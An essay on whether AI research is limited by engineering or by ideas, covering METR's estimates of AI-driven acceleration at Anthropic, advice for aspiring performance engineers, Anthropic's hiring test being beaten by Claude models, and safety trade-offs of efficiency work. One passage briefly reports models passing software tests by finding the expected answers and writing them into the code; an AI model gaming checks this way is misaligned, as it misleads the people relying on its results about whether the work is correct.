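Some people who study alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, think the field is missing basic concepts. John Wentworth, for example, wrote in the 2021 essay *The Plan* that the first step is to sort out our fundamental confusions about agency, or what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. Hiring more engineers would not solve this problem, because they can't build a reliable test for a property that nobody knows how to define.

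Jones's call for engineers in the same year concerned experiments on large language models, whereas Wentworth wanted a theory of which properties of an AI system to look for.

Interpretability is an example of what engineers can add once researchers have a usable concept. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic broke the activity of a very small language model, with only one layer, into "features", patterns that often correspond to something a person can recognise. By May 2024 the team had extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The basic method was much the same, but running it at that size meant handling far more data, and the only way to find out whether it would work on a commercial model was to build the software and try it.

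Wentworth's objection still applies to the next step. Researchers can't tell from a list of 34 million features which combination would count as a dangerous goal, or whether the method has missed it. Experiments might help them define such a goal. Bricken's team did need engineers, but that doesn't show that the rest of alignment research needs them as much.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

Coding agents offer a rough test of these views because they have greatly reduced the labour that engineering takes. If engineering had never held research back, that reduction should have changed little. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes from a small team that spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data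 and interviewing about 15 employees.

The figure is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which are a poor test of the weakness Sutskever complained of. A lab could become much faster at such tasks and still lack a fundamental idea.

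METR tentatively credited AI help with about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more productive researchers would have to be to double overall progress. Because progress also comes from larger training runs, they would have to find algorithmic improvements perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them also takes compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, each with an exponent of 0.5, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times. Cotra then raised the estimate to about ten, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

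The answer depends heavily on the exponent. Before that last adjustment, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour gives a range of about 3.5 to 7.4 times, while the 0.30 implied by Douglas's guess gives 10 to 38 times. The second range seems high even compared with the roughly 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. Either compute matters less than Douglas thought in 2024, or something besides labour has also increased.

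Tadepalli thinks that if AI makes researchers K times more productive, a sensible lab will also give them about K times more compute to test what they produce. With Greenblatt's exponents, progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, so labour accounts for only 55% of the growth and compute for the rest. Applying labour's share to METR's 80% attributes about 44% to AI help. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, because compute for experiments could have grown faster while compute for training did not.

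This argument infers what Anthropic did from what it had good reason to do, and the company may not have had enough spare chips to do it. Because You's figures cover all of Anthropic's computing, including the cost of serving customers, they don't settle whether it did. Spending that had been growing fourfold a year all along would also explain steady progress better than it would explain a sudden acceleration. Still, Tadepalli's argument shows why the 80% doesn't measure how scarce engineers were, since AI help may have been valuable partly because more compute came with it.

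The acceleration is hard to reconcile with the extreme view that extra labour is useless without extra compute, unless Tadepalli is right that compute increased too. It is better evidence that work had been too slow than that labs had hired too few people. Cotra compares the gain to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have achieved it at Anthropic. That fits Douglas's remark about Google's programmers.

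A model that writes an experiment's code may also suggest the experiment, find the bug that spoiled it or reduce the compute it needs, so the same tool could ease a shortage of ideas, taste, engineering or chips. METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop research from accelerating further and found none, but Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.

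## Preparing for this work when AI writes much of the code

The usual advice to people outside the labs who want to get in is to build something impressive and publish it. The best-known examples come from the 2024 conversation in which Douglas and Bricken told Patel how they and some of their colleagues got their jobs.

### How some engineers got noticed

Douglas had studied robotics, failed to get into the graduate programmes he wanted and joined the consulting firm McKinsey. He did his own research from ten at night until two in the morning, and for at least six hours a day at weekends. Google gave him free TPU time through a programme for outside researchers, which he used to try to scale up models that handle more than text. James Bradbury, then at Google, had thought he already knew everyone in the world who asked the kind of questions Douglas was asking online, so he got in touch.

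In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex and showed that results on small boards could predict results on larger ones. The work needed little compute because Jones had found a small-scale version of a question that labs were spending heavily to answer. Douglas thought the paper showed great engineering skill and understanding of the most topical problem of the time. According to Douglas, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to hire Jones as soon as it came out.

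Simon Boehm, who was on Anthropic's performance team by 2024, had written what Douglas considered the reference guide to fast matrix multiplication on a GPU. Douglas said work of that quality would get its author an interview immediately.

All three are success stories, so they don't show how often such projects lead to a job. Douglas also learned much of what made him valuable after his side projects got him hired at Google. Bradbury and a manager took him on as an experiment in pairing an enthusiastic newcomer with some of the best engineers they knew, and Douglas says those engineers taught him how systems and algorithms constrain each other. A good project also didn't replace the standard interviews. Bricken had to pass all of them, and Douglas said that everyone does. Bricken added that some candidates seem great but turn out to be unable to code.

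In May 2025 Douglas told Patel he thought anyone who wrote an extremely efficient transformer for Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips or Nvidia's GPUs would have a "pretty high likelihood" of a job offer. Bricken thought people with broad, deep electrical engineering skills could learn accelerator work fairly quickly.

### What a learner can practise without a cluster

Douglas is also one of the authors of *How to Scale Your Model* (2025), a free online book by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It teaches readers to work out how fast a model ought to run before they measure how fast it does run. The basic tool is the roofline model:

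shortest possible time = the larger of (operations / peak speed) and (bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Multiplying two n × n matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 2n³ operations. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, at two bytes per number, so it moves at least 6n² bytes and does at most n/3 operations per byte. An Nvidia H100 can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so the matrices have to be about 900 numbers wide before arithmetic becomes the limit. At 300 wide, even perfect code can reach only a third of the chip's peak speed, and an engineer who has done this calculation won't spend a week trying to exceed that.

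A reader can repeat every step of Boehm's guide, *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance* (2022), on one GPU. The guide starts with a simple program that runs at 1.3% of the speed of Nvidia's own library and improves it to about 94%. Most of the gain comes from moving less data. Neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses, blocks of numbers go into fast memory on the chip, and each thread calculates several results from the numbers it has loaded.

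Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* (2025) explains the main ways to parallelize work across many accelerators and gives measurements from runs on up to 512 GPUs. Stanford's course *Language Modeling from Scratch* has students write a transformer, a fast attention kernel and the code for training on several GPUs. To practice, a learner can rent an eight-GPU machine by the hour or use Google's JAX library to treat a laptop's processor as eight separate devices. The laptop setup can show whether a program splits a model correctly, but not whether it does so quickly.

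Research done on small machines can even matter at scale. In a public contest that Keller Jordan started in 2024, participants race to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy on eight H100s, and they soon cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. This work produced Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each training step. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later used Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. But on larger models some values inside attention grew uncontrollably, and Moonshot's engineers had to add a correction that the small models had not needed.

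Hardware failures are even harder to practise on. At the per-GPU failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, someone with eight GPUs would wait about eight months for the first failure. A learner can deliberately stop a process and check that training resumes correctly from its checkpoint. This is worthwhile, but it doesn't teach them to find the one chip among thousands that is silently producing wrong results, or to change code that hundreds of other researchers depend on.

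### Anthropic's hiring test

In early 2024 Anthropic began using a hiring test that gave people without contacts or a publication a more standard way to get hired. In January 2026 Tristan Hume described in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* how coding agents had repeatedly defeated the test. Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct software over many steps with little supervision.

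Hume, a lead on Anthropic's performance team, designed the test because the company was spending much more on accelerators and had too few performance engineers for its new size. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip that resembled a TPU. The starting program did one thing at a time, so they had to rearrange the work to use the chip's parallel parts. Hume kept machine learning out of the task because good engineers could learn it on the job. About 1,000 people completed the test in a year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance team. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees.

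Hume let candidates use AI, as they would at work. By May 2025, more than half of them would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then outperformed almost every candidate, so Hume found the point where it began to struggle, made that the starting point for a second version of the task, and cut the time limit to two hours.

That version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped at what looked like a hard limit on memory bandwidth, where most people also stop. When Hume told the model how few clock cycles a solution could take, it found a way around the limit. By the end of two hours it had matched the best human score, which was set by someone who had also relied heavily on Claude.

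Hume published these results for a comparable version of the test, in which fewer cycles are better:

| Model and conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours in test software that gives it extra computation | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session (about equal to the best human in two hours) | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours in the test software | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, many more than two hours | 1,548 |
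| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in improved test software | 1,363 |

With more time and better software around it, the same model cut its cycle count by 24%. In January 2026, the fastest human solution, written without a time limit, was still substantially better than any of these. Anthropic released the original problem for anyone to try and invited people who got below 1,487 cycles to send in their code and a résumé. The problem is good practice because it needs no accelerator. It is probably a weaker way to stand out now, because Anthropic has since released stronger models that an applicant could use.

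Hume next tried a problem based on one of the job's trickier optimisations, but Opus 4.5 solved that as well. Engineers on many platforms had struggled with similar problems, so the model had plenty of examples to learn from. The version in use by January 2026 consists of puzzles that use a tiny, deliberately strange instruction set. Hume supplies no debugging tools, so candidates have to decide whether to build some. Hume regretted that the puzzles resemble the job much less than the original test did.

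Douglas's 2025 advice has the same weakness as Hume's first test. A very fast transformer is as useful as ever, but an employer can no longer tell from the finished code who did the difficult part. Applicants now need to explain which measurements led them to each change and what they tried that failed. An agent can write a convincing explanation too, so the applicant's will probably count most in a live interview.

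### Why performance work was automated early

Later results suggest that Hume's experience was typical. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

The choice of model also makes a large difference to the people using it. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up. The trial was small and compared two models rather than AI with no AI, but its one task was ordinary performance engineering.

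Labs improve models at such work through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. A computer must be able to produce those scores with little compute. For performance work, it runs the new program, checks the output against the old program's and times the run. Douglas gave Patel the same explanation in 2025 for why models had improved faster at software than at almost anything else. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

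Checking an agent's work can be hard. Douglas noted that models sometimes pass a software test by finding the expected answers and writing them into the code. A fast kernel can also be slightly wrong in ways that a short test misses. For example, DeepSeek had to discover for itself that the H800's 8-bit sums were imprecise. An agent's speed-up is useful only if someone has designed a check that catches such problems.

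AI does much worse on tasks that have no good automatic score. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on verifiable and open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

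Much real systems work lies somewhere between the two. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which was most of Douglas's job in 2024. Inference code is easy to time, so ease of measurement can't fully explain where agents succeed. They probably struggled partly because inference code has to work with a lot of other code, whereas Hume's test and METR's script each gave the agent a self-contained problem.

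### Which skills may stay scarce

Hume's account of Anthropic's performance engineers fits this pattern. They still have plenty of work, but more of it is now tough debugging, designing systems, analysing performance, verifying that systems are correct and simplifying Claude's code. Hume found these skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context. Labs may find them hard to train into a model for much the same reason.

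The case for end-to-end ownership is fairly good. Douglas told Patel that thousands of Google's engineers could do a well-defined task as well as he could, and many probably better. He thought he had been useful because he picked important problems that no single team owned and solved all of each one, including the parts that were someone else's responsibility. Agents have made well-defined tasks even easier to get done, which should raise the value of someone who can define them and take responsibility for how the pieces fit together. But some of what Douglas described was persuading colleagues and getting past organisational obstacles, which technical reading doesn't teach.

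Skill at diagnosis looks less secure. If agents already succeed at 79% of OpenAI's training-run checks, people will soon do little routine monitoring. Working out why a run went wrong is harder, because the cause could lie in the data, the algorithm, the network or a single chip, and an agent may not get a clear signal when it has found the true cause. But agents can read every log at once, while ByteDance's engineers needed over eight hours of testing to find one faulty GPU. Engineers whose main advantage is patience with logs will probably lose that advantage.

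The evidence is strongest for learning to design measurements and choose experiments, since agents failed at similar tasks in the METR and Kapoor studies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Learners can practise these skills on small models by writing down a prediction before each experiment and finding out why any wrong predictions were wrong. This is also good training in the research taste that Douglas considered scarce in 2024.

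On current trends, none of these skills is safe for long. Kinniment and colleagues found that models succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, and that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year, to nearly seven working weeks by late 2027. These estimates come mainly from software tasks with checkable answers, so they are weaker evidence about judgement. But OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when a student starting a degree now would still be partway through it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues more reassuringly that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects jobs to change radically. Either way, it seems unwise to spend years specialising in work whose results a computer can score.

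Employers' descriptions of the work give this ranking some support. In a 2025 advertisement for performance engineers, Anthropic listed sample projects that included writing GPU kernels, but also tracking down network delays and designing a distributed system that keeps working when parts fail. It wanted people who would pick up work outside their job description. Hume wrote in January 2026 that the company still needed more strong engineers, even after its model had beaten nearly all of them on the test.

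Safety teams have wanted a somewhat different mix of skills. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed people in the field for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024). Safety teams at the large labs most wanted "iterators", MATS's term for people who can advance an existing research agenda through well-chosen experiments. Small organisations also put iterators first, followed by machine learning engineers. The interviews predate capable coding agents, which have probably reduced the demand for people who only implement other people's experiments.

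### Whether efficiency work makes AI more dangerous

Some people want to do this work because they worry about advanced AI, as Jones did when appealing for engineers in 2021. But making training more efficient also helps a lab build more capable models sooner. With the exponents discussed earlier, raising MFU from 30% to 40% would make research 14 to 22% faster, and most of a lab's research is not about safety.

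Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika argued in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that safety researchers should try to improve safety relative to general capabilities. Work on training efficiency does poorly by that standard. Suppose a lab gives 5% of its compute to safety and an engineer gets a third more work out of all the lab's compute. Safety researchers can run more experiments, but so can everyone else, and safety's share is still 5%. Meanwhile, governments and other outsiders have less time to prepare for whatever the lab builds. Methods also spread between companies. Anthropic was worried enough about this to remove material from METR's assessment that it said "could accelerate other AI developers".

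*Core Views on AI Safety* (Anthropic, 2023) argues for working at the frontier because some dangers may appear only in very capable models, and researchers need such models to find out which safety methods work on them. The interpretability work on Claude 3 Sonnet is a fair example of this kind of research. Efficiency can also decide whether a lab uses a safety measure. A company will more readily monitor all of its agents if that adds 1% to its costs than if it adds 20%. OpenAI says that an automated researcher could also work on alignment, but that this doesn't make rapid self-improvement desirable.

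If people who can do this work are as rare as Douglas and Joseph describe, each of them makes a real difference to how fast the lab moves, for better or worse. Engineers sometimes defend taking such a job by saying that someone else will if they don't, but that defence is weak when so few people could replace them.

Anthropic's argument supports building tools for interpretability, monitoring and testing more strongly than it supports speeding up pretraining. Building these tools takes many of the same skills as pretraining work, and more of the benefit goes to safety. Engineers can also do it outside the labs, at organisations such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute. An engineer who chooses pretraining efficiency instead is betting that their employer will use its lead more responsibly than its competitors would, and has little control over whether it does.
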